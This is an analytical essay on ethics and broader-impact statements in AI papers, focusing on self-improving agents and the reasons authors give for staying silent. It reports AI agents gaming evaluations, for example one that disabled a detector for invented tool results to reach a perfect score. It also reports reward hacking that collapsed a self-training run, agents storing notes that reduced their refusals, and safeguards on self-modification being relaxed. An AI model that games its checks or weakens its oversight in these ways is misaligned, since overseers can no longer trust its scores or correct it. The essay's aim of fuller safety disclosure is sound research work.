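*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) looked at 133 papers from the 2024 meeting of ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval. ISMIR offered authors an optional extra page for ethics, outside the length limit. Only 37 papers (28%) used it, and their statements averaged 169 words, the same as at NeurIPS four years earlier, when statements were mandatory there. Six of the 37 statements mentioned only that an ethics board had approved the study, and 29 papers (22%) discussed ethical implications on the extra page.

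NIME, a conference on new musical instruments and interfaces, requires an ethics statement. Of its 50 papers on AI from 2024 and 2025, 49 had one, but most of the statements were a single paragraph about matters such as funding, consent and conflicts of interest. The authors were following NIME's instructions, which list those topics and are not mainly about consequences for society. Some papers discussed such consequences elsewhere, so counting only the ethics sections would underestimate how much authors engaged with them.

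Authors may also avoid subjects that could cause them trouble. Barnett and colleagues examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen of the 25 had an ethics statement, and two of those statements discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 statements at ISMIR. Legal caution is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the samples are small and the two sets of papers cover different kinds of work.

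Asking authors a specific question evidently helps get some facts reported. *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) covers NeurIPS papers that used crowdsourced workers. In 2020, 12% of these papers disclosed what the workers were paid and 18% discussed review by an ethics board. The 2021 checklist asked about both. Disclosure of pay rose sharply, but the other disclosures did not rise significantly. A payment rate is also much easier to supply than a forecast of social consequences.

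### Did writing a statement change any research?

These counts can't show whether requiring impact statements changed what authors did. Authors write the published statement at the end of a project, and it leaves out any plan they dropped because they had thought about the consequences. We also can't tell whether the requirement caused what they did write. The GPT-3 team might have written its 4,337 words without it, and there is no comparable group of NeurIPS 2020 authors who were exempt.

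The requirement was unlikely to have large effects in its first year because NeurIPS announced it when many projects were already well advanced. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors mostly described the impact of work they had finished, and suggested interviewing researchers later to learn whether writing the statements had influenced their next projects.

The closest evidence is about reviewers' ethics flags rather than authors' impact statements. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched ICLR's public reviews for flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn. They found 1,857, matched 446 of them to later public versions, and compared the parts the reviewer had objected to in the submission with the same parts in the later version.

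In 217 cases (49%), the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), they mainly changed how they described the work, such as by adding limitations or softening claims. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed their methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers, restricting access to data or adding safety tests.

The 17% may overstate or understate the flags' influence. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and the study has no comparable group of unflagged papers to show how often they would have made similar changes without a flag. But the sample would also exclude anyone who abandoned a project because of a flag. Some reviewers may also have been wrong, in which case leaving the method alone was reasonable.

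Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. One of the three had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

An impact statement would probably have less influence than a flag at the same stage, because a flag comes from someone who can affect whether the paper is accepted. But flags always arrive after submission, while authors can draft a statement before they run the first experiment, when the design is still easy to change. The low figure for flags is therefore weak evidence about how much influence an early statement could have.

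## What do papers on self-improving agents say about their own impact?

Researchers who build self-improving agents often name risks specific to self-modification, such as unintended changes or code that people can no longer understand. Their usual safeguard is a sandbox, which limits harm during the experiment but not once other people have the code. Some researchers leave their most worrying result out of the broader impact statement.

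These observations come from six papers, five of them from 2025 and 2026. The papers aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common any kind of statement is. All six include something about impact, but at least one other team, working on a related training method, answered only "N/A" and called its work foundational.

### Which harms do researchers name?

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper has the most detailed discussion, with a safety section, an ethics statement and an appendix on safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, the loop "could amplify misalignment over successive generations," and that repeated self-modification could produce logic too complex for people to oversee. In the ethics statement, they add that a stronger coding agent could help someone write harmful code. They are confident that their experiments were "never unsafe,"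 but say that scaled-up versions could be unsafe.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on speed. Its agents can rewrite the procedure that produces their own changes, and such systems might evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret." An appendix discusses how agents could game the evaluator and amplify human bias. Bias could enter through one of the agents' tasks, which was to predict which papers real conferences had accepted. The best agents typically agreed with about 71% of the decisions. If the original reviewers unfairly favored certain kinds of papers, the agents would learn to do the same, and anyone who used them to screen submissions would apply that bias more consistently than human reviewers do. The safety discussion does not cover misuse of the released code.

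Shorter statements can still be specific. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents share their experience with one another, and its impact statement lists three risks in one sentence. The agents could develop in directions "misaligned with human intent," use a lot of computing power, or write code so unclear that the system becomes difficult to understand.

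*G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one model writes questions and hints, and another trains itself to answer as if it had seen the hints. No person rates the answers. The paper calls the main risk "value drift," meaning the model may come to favor elaborate answers over helpful or safe ones. It also warns that criminals could use the method to refine scams or scripts for cyberattacks.

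The Gödel Agent statement is vaguer. Yin and colleagues say that self-modification may lead to "unpredictable behavior," but their examples are errors and unintended outputs, which almost any software can produce.

Yu and colleagues' study of forgetting is a good example of a risk that follows directly from a paper's contribution. They propose a way to fix forgetting, but recognize that the fix could itself do harm. An agent that keeps its abilities as it changes is more reliable, but it is also more persistent, which is bad if someone misuses it or it behaves in ways nobody intended. Developers might also build the method into large systems "with limited human oversight."

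By the same reasoning, a method that protects what an agent has learned will also protect its mistakes. In Yu and colleagues' memory experiment, notes that the agent had repeatedly judged successful became harder to delete. Average accuracy on old tasks fell from 83.9% to 83.3% with this protection, compared with 81.6% without it. But a false note that the agent kept misjudging as successful would also become harder to delete. A similar method might help agents keep the safety training that they lost in Shao and colleagues' experiments, though Yu and colleagues tested only whether agents kept their abilities.

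Faster AI research is the harm that researchers in this field have the most reason to discuss, but a paper can present it purely as a benefit. In the Darwin Gödel Machine abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that automation, if done safely, would accelerate AI development and let people enjoy its benefits "much sooner." They don't discuss this acceleration as a possible danger in either their safety section or their ethics statement.

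### Does the protection match the harm?

A sandbox is a sensible precaution while an experiment runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments ran agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access. *Hyperagents* used containers with no general access to outside networks and with limits on memory and computing power. An agent in such an environment has little chance of deleting the researchers' files or reaching somebody else's computer.

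Weng and colleagues used a sandbox, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but a sandbox does little about the three risks they name. Inside one, an agent can still develop in an unwanted direction, its code is just as hard to read, and the experiment uses just as much computing power. A spending limit would address the computing power. To keep the code understandable, the team could have required a person to understand each change before the program kept it, though this would have slowed the search considerably.

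Yin and colleagues propose a sandbox and clear rules on what an agent may change. The rules suit the harm better than the sandbox does, since they restrict what the agent can become and not just where it runs. But the ethics statement gives no example of a rule. It also describes both measures as things that "should" happen, and does not make clear whether the team followed them in its own experiments.

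After publication, safety depends on what researchers release and who downloads it. In the ethics statement for the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues promise to leave out any component that grants elevated access to a computer, turn on a sandbox by default, and document the intended use. They also discourage people from running the agents without a sandbox or in settings where security matters. Anyone who wants to misuse the code can turn the sandbox off, but the default can still protect careless users, who may well outnumber malicious ones.

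The same statement is less convincing on whether the benefits of the research outweigh its risks. Zhang and colleagues believe they do, and mention better methods for auditable self-improvement and a demonstration of practical safeguards, but they do not compare these benefits with the risks. They also confusingly describe the scope of self-improvement as the agent's own code "and evaluation harnesses." Taken literally, this would mean that agents could edit the tests that scored them. The main text mentions only the agent's own code, so the line is probably just loosely worded, but it concerns one of the most important safeguards in the experiment.

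Zhang and colleagues released the complete logs of the *Hyperagents* experiments, including failures, so that others could audit them. This is a useful protection because outsiders such as Wang, Zhang and Shao need such records to look for evaluator tampering.

The release also gives other people the improved agents, and one of the paper's main results suggests that these could be useful for purposes their makers never chose. The researchers used improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and robot control to build agents that grade solutions to mathematics problems. Within 50 iterations, the best of these agents typically scored 0.63 out of 1, while the original procedure typically produced agents that scored 0. Part of that gap exists because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format. Still, a procedure that carries over from robots to mathematics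 might also carry over to hacking. The researchers did not test this, and a sandbox in their own laboratory would not stop other people from using the released agents that way.

Huang and colleagues suggest different protections for each risk they name. For value drift, they recommend a final safety check or occasional human checkpoints during training. Both suit the risk well, but the paper's main results include no safety check. All seven scores measure chat, instruction following or mathematics, so readers can't tell whether the model became less safe.

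To prevent misuse, Huang and colleagues recommend applying the method only to models that already have robust safety training, and filtering the output, but a criminal would ignore both recommendations. One of the two models in the paper's experiments was a base model, which had not gone through instruction tuning. They present their success with both models as evidence that the method works "regardless of prior alignment stages." That is a strength for most users, but it also means that the method can be useful without the safety training they recommend.

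### Relevant results outside the statements

The Darwin Gödel Machine's safety section cites an experiment in which agents tried to stop the language model from inventing tool results, and presents it as a sign that self-improvement could make AI safer. The agent with the perfect score had disabled the detector for invented results without fixing the underlying problem. Zhang and colleagues describe this openly in an appendix and print the code that the agent changed. But the safety section includes only the hopeful half of the experiment, along with the statement that there was "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior."

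That sentence may still be true, because the edit may not have been deliberate. The omission matters because the safety section warns in general terms about benchmarks that fail to capture what people want, even though the researchers had a clear example from their own system.

The abstract of the same paper lists "human oversight" among the safety precautions, while an appendix says that the program evaluates proposed changes "without any human intervention." Both can be correct because people monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and could trace any change afterward in the archive, but did not have to approve a change before the program kept it. Someone who reads only the abstract could easily assume closer supervision.

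Yin and colleagues could have made their warning about unpredictable behavior much more concrete by citing their own results. They ran 100 trials on a set of mathematics problems in several languages. Performance fell temporarily in 92% of the trials, and in 14% the final agent was worse than the initial one. In 4%, the agent stopped unexpectedly, usually because it had broken the code it used to improve itself.

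Yin and colleagues also tested an unrestricted version of the agent, which scored 90.6% on the same mathematics benchmark, compared with 64.2% for the restricted one. Such gains came mainly from the agent spontaneously asking stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for help with some tasks. The team had given it a tool for calling language models, so this was not an escape, and they treat it as a sign of the agent's potential. But an agent that sends its work to an outside company's model could also run up a bill or pass on private data. This would have been a far better example for the ethics statement than "errors or unintended outputs."

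Weng and colleagues had figures for two of the risks they named, unclear code and computing costs. Their best agent on SWE-bench scored 71.0% after eight rounds of changes that added 9,663 lines of code, or about 1,200 lines per round. On Polyglot, four rounds added 8,677 lines, or almost 2,200 per round. A person would need a long time to review changes of that size. One full run on SWE-bench cost about $13,000. The paper reports these figures, but its impact statement contains no numbers, so both risks sound more hypothetical than they were.

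Sharing experience between agents may also create a risk. The best agent in this system drew on 17 earlier agents, while the best agent in the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the team ran for comparison drew on 9. Weng and colleagues reasonably present this as an advantage, because useful discoveries spread instead of dying out in one branch. Bad habits could spread in the same way. An instruction to skip certificate checks, like the one in Roesner and Kohno's experiment, could reach agents that are not descended from the one that wrote it.

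Huang and colleagues saw something close to value drift in their own experiments. After two successful rounds of self-training, they tried a third on one of the models, and it collapsed. The model's answers had become so short that an automatic filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs of training examples. The researchers think the collapse was partly caused by reward hacking. The model that wrote the hints had found increasingly odd ones that raised its reward without giving useful guidance.

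The paper reports this in its limitations section, immediately before the broader impacts section, which says only that drift "may" happen. The collapse was easy to notice because the filter stopped the run. A gradual loss of safety over the first two rounds would have been much harder to see, which is a good reason to check the model after every round rather than only at the end.

### Bold claims and cautious statements

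A paper's ambitions can be hard to reconcile with its warnings. The table compares phrases from five papers' main claims with what the same researchers write about safety.

| Paper | What the researchers hope for | What they write about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent (Yin and colleagues) | An agent that can improve itself "without any limitation" | "Clear rules should limit the scope of changes" |
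| Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang and colleagues) | A path that "unfolds into endless innovation" | Scaled-up versions could be unsafe |
| *Hyperagents* (Zhang and colleagues) | "Self-accelerating progress on any computable task" | Safeguards may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" |
| *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng and colleagues) | "Fully autonomous agent improvement" | People must "establish appropriate boundaries" |
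| *G-Zero* (Huang and colleagues) | Systems "completely independent of human ground truth" | Human checkpoints may be needed |

Researchers can reasonably build an autonomous system and want limits on how people use it. The conflict is sharpest in the Gödel Agent paper, because its main contribution is removing human constraints. Yin and colleagues conclude by looking forward to a future in which language models, "rather than human-designed constraints," determine what AI systems can do, yet in their ethics statement they ask for human-designed constraints. They may have different constraints in mind, such as limits on an agent's access to other computers rather than on how it solves problems, but they don't say so.

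*G-Zero* says that training without human feedback could help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, but that the lack of direct human feedback could also cause value drift. The evidence for the benefit is thin. After two rounds, the average test score rose from 33.95% to 35.43% for one model and from 42.77% to 43.90% for the other, and each result came from a single run. Even a much larger gain would show only that a model can train itself to do better on these tests, not that people could supervise the result.

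Zhang and colleagues are more careful in what they claim for *Hyperagents*. They write in the introduction that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement," and they report in an appendix that progress leveled off within a few hundred iterations. These details help readers judge the paper's warning about systems that evolve faster than people can audit them, which applies to future versions rather than the agents in the paper.

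The researchers hope to relax some safeguards, though. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's safety section, Zhang and colleagues list as a safeguard that agents could change only their own code. In the conclusion, they look forward to agents that rewrite their training programs and update the language model itself. In an appendix, they suggest letting agents edit the process that decides which of them produce new versions. They also mention a possible additional safeguard in the safety section, a part of the system that agents could never modify and that could halt the rest.

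*Hyperagents* has already relaxed one such safeguard. The paper says that keeping the selection and evaluation of agents fixed improves "experimental stability and safety," and then calls letting agents change both a promising direction. In a small experiment, the researchers let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which at first picked them at random. The best agents from these runs scored 0.491 on average across two tasks, compared with 0.428 when the choice stayed random and 0.532 with a rule the researchers wrote. The differences could be due to chance, and the paper reports no harm from the change. But a later system built on the same code may let agents change the rule, which the main experiments kept fixed.

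The term "recursive self-improvement" is also a poor guide to which harms a paper should discuss. *SpecForge* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a coding agent that writes descriptions of existing software, generates new code from them, tests that code, and revises the descriptions when tests fail. Neither the language model nor the procedure that searches for better descriptions changes. This version has no obvious route to an intelligence explosion, though a future one might have wider effects.

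The system is more likely to cause ordinary harms, such as copying security flaws. It generates its tests from the existing software and keeps only those that the software passes. If the software has a security flaw, a test may count the flaw as correct behavior, and the agent may then write it into the description. Cheng and colleagues show that the descriptions help agents translate software into other programming languages, so the translated software could have the same flaw. For a system like this, a warning about copied security flaws would be more useful than one about loss of control.

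## Why do some researchers decline to discuss broader impacts, and are their reasons good?

Researchers who decline to discuss broader impacts often explain why, and some of their reasons are good ones for leaving out certain forecasts. They are much weaker reasons to omit the discussion entirely, especially in a paper that presents a better way for AI to improve itself.

Much of the evidence on what authors write when they disclaim responsibility comes from *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022). It covers papers from NeurIPS 2021, the year after the conference's only round of mandatory impact statements. The researchers searched for phrases such as "societal impact", found a discussion in 768 papers, about a third of the total, and analyzed a random sample of 231. Every paper in the sample discussed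 societal impact, so the study can't show why the other two thirds of papers didn't.

### Foundational work with no direct application

A general method can have thousands of uses, and its inventors don't choose how others use it. Any harm they listed might apply equally to every other paper on the subject, so readers would learn little from it.

In *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies*, He, He and colleagues (2026) present a new method of reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. Their program chooses each movement of a simulated robot in a single pass through a neural network, while some rival methods need many. They answer "N/A" to the NeurIPS question about impact because the work is foundational and they see no direct impact "beyond general advances in reinforcement learning." For this paper, that is a fair reason to skip the discussion. The method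 might someday help somebody build a military robot, but so might a better battery, and NeurIPS doesn't ask authors to discuss effects that indirect.

Some authors go further and write that theoretical work has no societal impact. Liu and colleagues found this claim in 18 of the statements they read (7.8%). Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, found similar claims in 35 preprints from NeurIPS 2020, and object that researchers often assume that general-purpose algorithms are neutral. Their example is software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Developers built it for product reviews, and people later used it to predict suicidal intent. The developers could not have prevented this, but they could have explained what kind of text their software was built to handle.

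The argument that foundational work doesn't need a discussion of broader impacts is weakest for research on self-improvement, because it assumes that a method does harm only through a later application. One of the outcomes people fear most from this research is AI that improves faster than anyone can supervise it. A better method for improving AI contributes to that outcome directly, even if nobody uses it to build a weapon or run a scam.

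Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Algorithmic progress here means improvements in how developers train models, as opposed to increases in computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year, developers need only about one-sixth as much computing power as the year before to train a model of the same ability.

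Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects that AI progress could speed up as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan concludes that, because people remain uncertain about alignment, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

A university team could reply that these figures describe large companies, and that its own small experiment will probably never affect them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, partly supports this reply by describing how many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A team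 that could afford only the smaller run would have little idea how much its technique mattered. But this uncertainty also weakens the reply, since a technique that looks minor in a university could be important in a company. Davidson thinks scale dependence makes an intelligence explosion less likely, though probably only slightly.

The evidence on algorithms also applies more directly to some self-improvement papers than to others. Kaplan and Epoch AI discuss how efficiently developers train models, while many self-improving agents change only their scaffolds. A better scaffold speeds up AI development mainly if people use the agent for AI research, so its effect is less direct.

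Researchers who decline to discuss broader impacts because their work is foundational can check that reason against their own introductions. The abstract of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper presents faster AI development as a way for people to get its benefits sooner. If the link between a method and faster development is direct enough for a paper to mention the benefits, the paper can mention the risks too.

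A paper can also contribute to self-improvement without proposing an agent. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon et al., 2026) presents a program that writes new customer service tasks for testing agents. One model that had solved 82% to 94% of the older tasks solved only 28% to 61% of the new ones. The team answered "N/A" on broader impacts because it had contributed a way to evaluate agents, not a more capable system, and considered any path to harm "indirect and generic." That is reasonable for a benchmark used only to measure agents. But a self-improving agent needs an evaluator, and a program that keeps producing difficult tasks with checkable answers could supply one. The path to harm is less indirect if authors recommend their benchmark for that purpose.

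### Consequences that nobody can foresee

In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl and colleagues write that predicting the effects of a general-purpose technology is difficult even for social scientists and ethicists who have studied the task. They also warn that a statement that underestimates or omits some risks can give readers a false sense of security, so a poor forecast could be worse than none.

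Self-improvement is an especially hard case. Conitzer argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. In the past two years, leading models have shown several new kinds of safety failure, and Conitzer isn't sure that researchers clearly anticipated them.

Boyarskaya and colleagues accept the difficulty but still want authors to try. They cite a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1982. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't tell what needs changing. By the time they can tell, change has become slow and expensive. Authors who wait for certainty may therefore give their warning too late for it to be of much use.

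Researchers miss some harms because they consider too few possible causes. Liu and colleagues found that 33 (14%) of the statements they read discussed malicious users, often with the same examples, such as deepfakes and surveillance. They suggest that authors also consider what could go wrong when users mean well. This is good advice for research on self-improving agents, because several of the documented failures involved no attacker. For example, an agent stored notes that made it less likely to refuse harmful requests, though nobody had tricked it into doing so.

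The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished two ways for forecasts to fail. A failure of nerve is being unable to imagine entirely new possibilities, while a failure of imagination is not picturing in enough detail how they will turn out. In 2020, Boyarskaya and colleagues were less worried about failures of nerve, because excitement about AI had already made people willing to imagine almost anything. Self-improvement may be an exception, because an intelligence explosion sounds strange enough that a sensible researcher could dismiss it without looking at the arguments.

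Authors can also admit that they don't know what impact their work will have. Boyarskaya and colleagues quote one team that was certain its method "will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences," and another that found the broader impact of its theoretical work "difficult to ascertain." They criticize the first for overconfidence and praise the second for admitting uncertainty, but warn that such admissions can have pitfalls. An author who writes only that the future is uncertain tells readers very little.

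Nobody can reasonably expect researchers to predict in a conference paper whether or when an intelligence explosion will happen. But if an agent disabled its own error detector during their experiment, they can report that without predicting anything.

### Lack of expertise

Most computer scientists have no training in assessing social consequences. Prunkl and colleagues compare asking them to do so with asking an ethicist whether computers can feasibly implement a definition of fairness, a request people might think inappropriate. If thousands of authors each write a shallow paragraph, the field may come to believe that a paragraph is enough, which Prunkl and colleagues call the trivialization of ethics.

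Researchers in other fields have struggled with similar requests. Prunkl and colleagues describe a case studied by Owen and Goldberg, in which a British funding agency asked nanoscientists to list the risks of their proposed research, including risks to society. Very few applicants addressed environmental impacts, and none addressed future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety risks. In interviews, these applicants said they had lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth." Those who considered larger impacts had involved specialists from other disciplines.

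The nanoscience study suggests that researchers need help with impact statements, but that is a weak reason to say nothing. Prunkl and colleagues themselves think that AI researchers are well placed to anticipate applications of their work and to identify its technical risks. Many of the important questions about self-improving agents are technical. The team that built an agent knows whether the agent could edit its own tests, and can measure whether it still refuses dangerous requests after 50 rounds of changes. An economist would have to get this information from the team. The team probably has no special insight into how automated research would affect wages, and can leave that question to economists.

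Liu and colleagues quote a reviewer who said that a paper's authors should at least be able to discuss how the ethical concerns the reviewer had raised affected the value of their model, though they did not have to "fix" those concerns.

Prunkl and colleagues intend their list of dangers as a warning to conferences, and think a requirement should continue only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. An author could oppose a universal requirement on these grounds and still have good reason to discuss the risks of a particular agent.

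### Speculation and hype

Conitzer traces academics' caution about grand AI predictions to the "AI winters," periods when the field had a bad reputation because researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. The field responded by emphasizing rigorous results over forecasts. At a 2017 meeting in Asilomar, California, a stranger's first question to Conitzer was when the intelligence explosion would happen. Unlike the futurists at the meeting, the academics were uncomfortable with such questions.

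Skeptics also have newer reasons to be suspicious of claims about runaway AI. A company preparing to sell shares could benefit if investors believe its AI will soon design its own successor. Researchers have also described many systems as recursive without testing whether the systems became better at improving themselves. A skeptic could reasonably worry that a paragraph about runaway AI in an otherwise careful paper would lend academic credibility to a sales pitch.

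Conitzer agrees that people should be skeptical of companies' claims, and that there is less direct evidence for recursive self-improvement than for AI's risks to computer security. But Conitzer wonders whether any company would advertise how much damage its product can do. AI can also do so much already that discussing its risks no longer requires much speculation. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, but METR's study supports it.

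Caution can lead to bad predictions. Conitzer notes that before deep learning, AI researchers learned that their methods often performed disappointingly on large problems or in messy real-world conditions. More recently, some methods have worked much better than researchers expected. Someone who remembers only the disappointments will tend to underestimate how well future methods will work.

The worry about hype is a good reason to leave out warnings that don't fit the paper. A paper on a program that adjusts a prompt's wording to address one kind of spreadsheet error doesn't need to discuss human extinction. ICML similarly exempts authors from addressing every "speculative" use of a general method. But a measured drop in how often an agent refuses requests is a result. Reporting it can hardly damage the field's credibility, but omitting it could if somebody else discovers it later.

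### One paper among thousands

About 500 papers on recursive self-improvement appeared in the second quarter of 2026, so the effect of any one of them is probably small. If 2,000 appear in a year and each contributes equally to that year's progress, withdrawing one would delay the field by a little over four hours. The delay would be even shorter if another team was about to publish the same idea.

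Liu and colleagues found a related argument in statements that attribute a paper's risks to its whole subfield. One team acknowledged that methods for clustering data can raise fairness and privacy problems, but did not expect its own method to add any harm "beyond what is already known." Ethics reviewers sometimes accepted such reasoning. One reviewer thought people could misuse a method for generating images, but that this risk was hardly unique to the paper and should not keep it out of the conference.

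This is often a good argument for publishing, but it doesn't follow that authors should say nothing about impacts. Most authors surveyed in 2020 spent less than two hours on their statements, so even a small benefit to readers could justify the effort. If every author relies on this argument, nobody describes the papers' combined harm, just as every developer in a race can point out that a rival would go ahead anyway.

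Papers also contribute very unequally. An average delay of four hours could mean that most papers have no effect while a few move the field forward by months. Authors usually present their work as an important advance in the abstract, so it is inconsistent for them to call it insignificant when discussing harm.

Authors don't all have to repeat a warning that applies to their whole subfield. Liu and colleagues recommend distinguishing the risks specific to a paper from those shared across the subfield, and discussing the specific ones first. Prunkl and colleagues want conferences to encourage authors to cite good impact statements by others. A citation may be enough to cover a shared risk, but only the authors can describe what was unusual about their own system.

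### Warnings that could spread the danger

A description of a danger can help people who want to cause it, or who don't care whether they do. McCandlish gave this reason for Anthropic's redactions in METR's study, writing that to publish exactly what was speeding up the company's research "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." The statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument applies especially well to self-improvement, because the details that would best explain the danger may also be the ones competitors most want.

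Conference reviewers occasionally raise a similar concern. Liu and colleagues report that an ethics reviewer at NeurIPS 2021 advised one team to remove an example of an attack from its paper.

However, a warning usually needs far less detail than a set of instructions. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Most researchers who publish conference papers have even less reason for secrecy, because they explain their method in full and often release the code. A sentence about how somebody might misuse the method adds little to what they have already disclosed. Researchers who believe such a sentence would be dangerous should be much more worried about the code.

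McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and also gives commercial sensitivity as a reason for them. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. Companies can sometimes share useful information without revealing their methods. A month later, for example, Kaplan published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Readers can get some idea from the curve of how quickly the models improved, but competitors can't learn from it how to improve their own.

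Authors have a good reason to withhold working details, such as the specifics of an unpatched flaw in a sandbox that many laboratories use, but they can still disclose that an agent escaped.

### Someone else's responsibility

Researchers who publish a method can't control or regulate how other people use it. Liu and colleagues found that authors often left it to practitioners or future researchers to identify and reduce harms. Prunkl and colleagues partly agree with this reasoning. An impact requirement can give the false impression that individual technical researchers are best placed to make ethical judgments about their work, when reducing harm takes many different people.

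Funders can also ask for changes before a project begins, whereas conference reviewers see it when it is finished. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to plan for impact throughout their proposals.

But funders and governments need information that researchers have. California's AI safety law, SB 53, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations per training run as a starting point. McCandlish said that this threshold could miss some capable models, because better algorithms now achieve more with less computing power. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. Officials can't keep such a threshold up to date unless developers and researchers tell them how much computing power new methods save.

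Authors also affect how safely others can use their work when they decide what an agent may change about itself and whether the released code runs in a sandbox by default. Liu and colleagues argue that calling a method neutral falsely separates design from deployment. They suggest that doing so in writing could strengthen authors' belief that the consequences are beyond their control.

Authors who passed responsibility to practitioners often just told them to take "care" or use "caution." Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 of the 231 statements (11%), and had put one into practice in only five.

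Governments should decide whether to license or pause powerful AI, since they have the authority to do so. But they can't decide well if the people who understand the systems don't describe them.

### Which papers can reasonably say little?

The table shows how these reasons apply to different kinds of papers. Its entries are judgments about what the arguments support, and some conferences ask for less than these entries suggest.

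| Kind of paper | Best reason to say little | What the reason doesn't excuse |
|---|---|---|
| A proof about learning systems | It has no direct application | A result that shows how to defeat a safeguard |
| A training method tested on simulated robots | The path to harm is long | Claims that it will speed up AI development generally |
| A benchmark for agents | People will use it only to measure agents | Recommending it as an evaluator for self-improvement |
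| A memory for one narrow task | An intelligence explosion would be speculative | Unsafe habits that the agent stored and reused |
| An agent that edits its own scaffold | Forecasting social effects takes other expertise | Gamed tests, misuse of the code, faster AI research |
| A better improvement procedure | Some details could help reckless developers | The possibility that progress will outrun supervision |

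A team with a mathematical proof can often discuss its broader impacts in one sentence. But none of the seven reasons justifies saying nothing when a team has built a better self-improvement procedure, because each justifies omitting only part of the discussion. The team can leave out predictions about wages, cite an existing discussion of the field's risks and withhold a dangerous detail, but it must still explain what happens if the procedure works.

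### Incentives that explain silence without justifying it

Authors may also stay silent because writing about harm could work against their own interests. Readers can't tell from an empty section why it was left empty, so it would be unfair to assume that any particular team was protecting itself.

The most ordinary reason is lack of time. Prunkl and colleagues expect researchers under deadline pressure to work on the paper and neglect the statement, particularly when the statement has little effect on acceptance. At NeurIPS, the page limit also restricts space. These pressures are real, but they are better reasons for a short discussion than for none, and a team can avoid the time pressure by starting earlier.

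Authors may also fear that openness will hurt their chances of acceptance. NeurIPS acknowledges in its checklist that authors might expect reviewers to reject a paper for being fully honest about its limitations. It answers that it would be worse if reviewers discovered limitations the authors had not acknowledged, and it tells reviewers not to penalize honesty. Still, the conference accepted flagged papers less often in 2021, perhaps for other reasons, so an author could reasonably be nervous.

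Employers can add to the pressure. Prunkl and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to play down risks that threaten their business or expose them to lawsuits. Their researchers may write a statement that discusses only minor risks, which a count of opt-outs would miss. Academics face some of the same pressure, since emphasizing the benefits of one's research is already standard practice.

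Conference rules can also make it easy to say nothing about broader impacts. An ICML author does nothing wrong by using the template sentence where the conditions allow it, but permission to use it is not evidence that the work is harmless. Because the wording is always the same, readers can't tell whether a team spent a week considering the consequences or ten seconds pasting the sentence.

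## What would a useful impact statement for a self-improving agent contain?

A useful impact statement for a self-improving agent would report facts that only its builders know, such as which parts of itself the agent could change and what unwanted things it did. Published guidance can help authors write one, though nobody seems to have tested whether authors who follow it write better statements or do safer research. Some of the most useful facts depend on decisions the team must make before its first experiment.

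### What published guidance recommends

When NeurIPS introduced its requirement in 2020, authors had few models to follow. Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues responded with *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, a set of unofficial suggestions from GovAI, which studies AI governance. They hoped that practice in assessing impact would gradually teach machine learning researchers more about governing technology. The guide includes examples of good statements, which authors surveyed that year wanted most. Prunkl and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the guide, warn that too little guidance may lead to poor statements and that very prescriptive instructions could lead to boilerplate.

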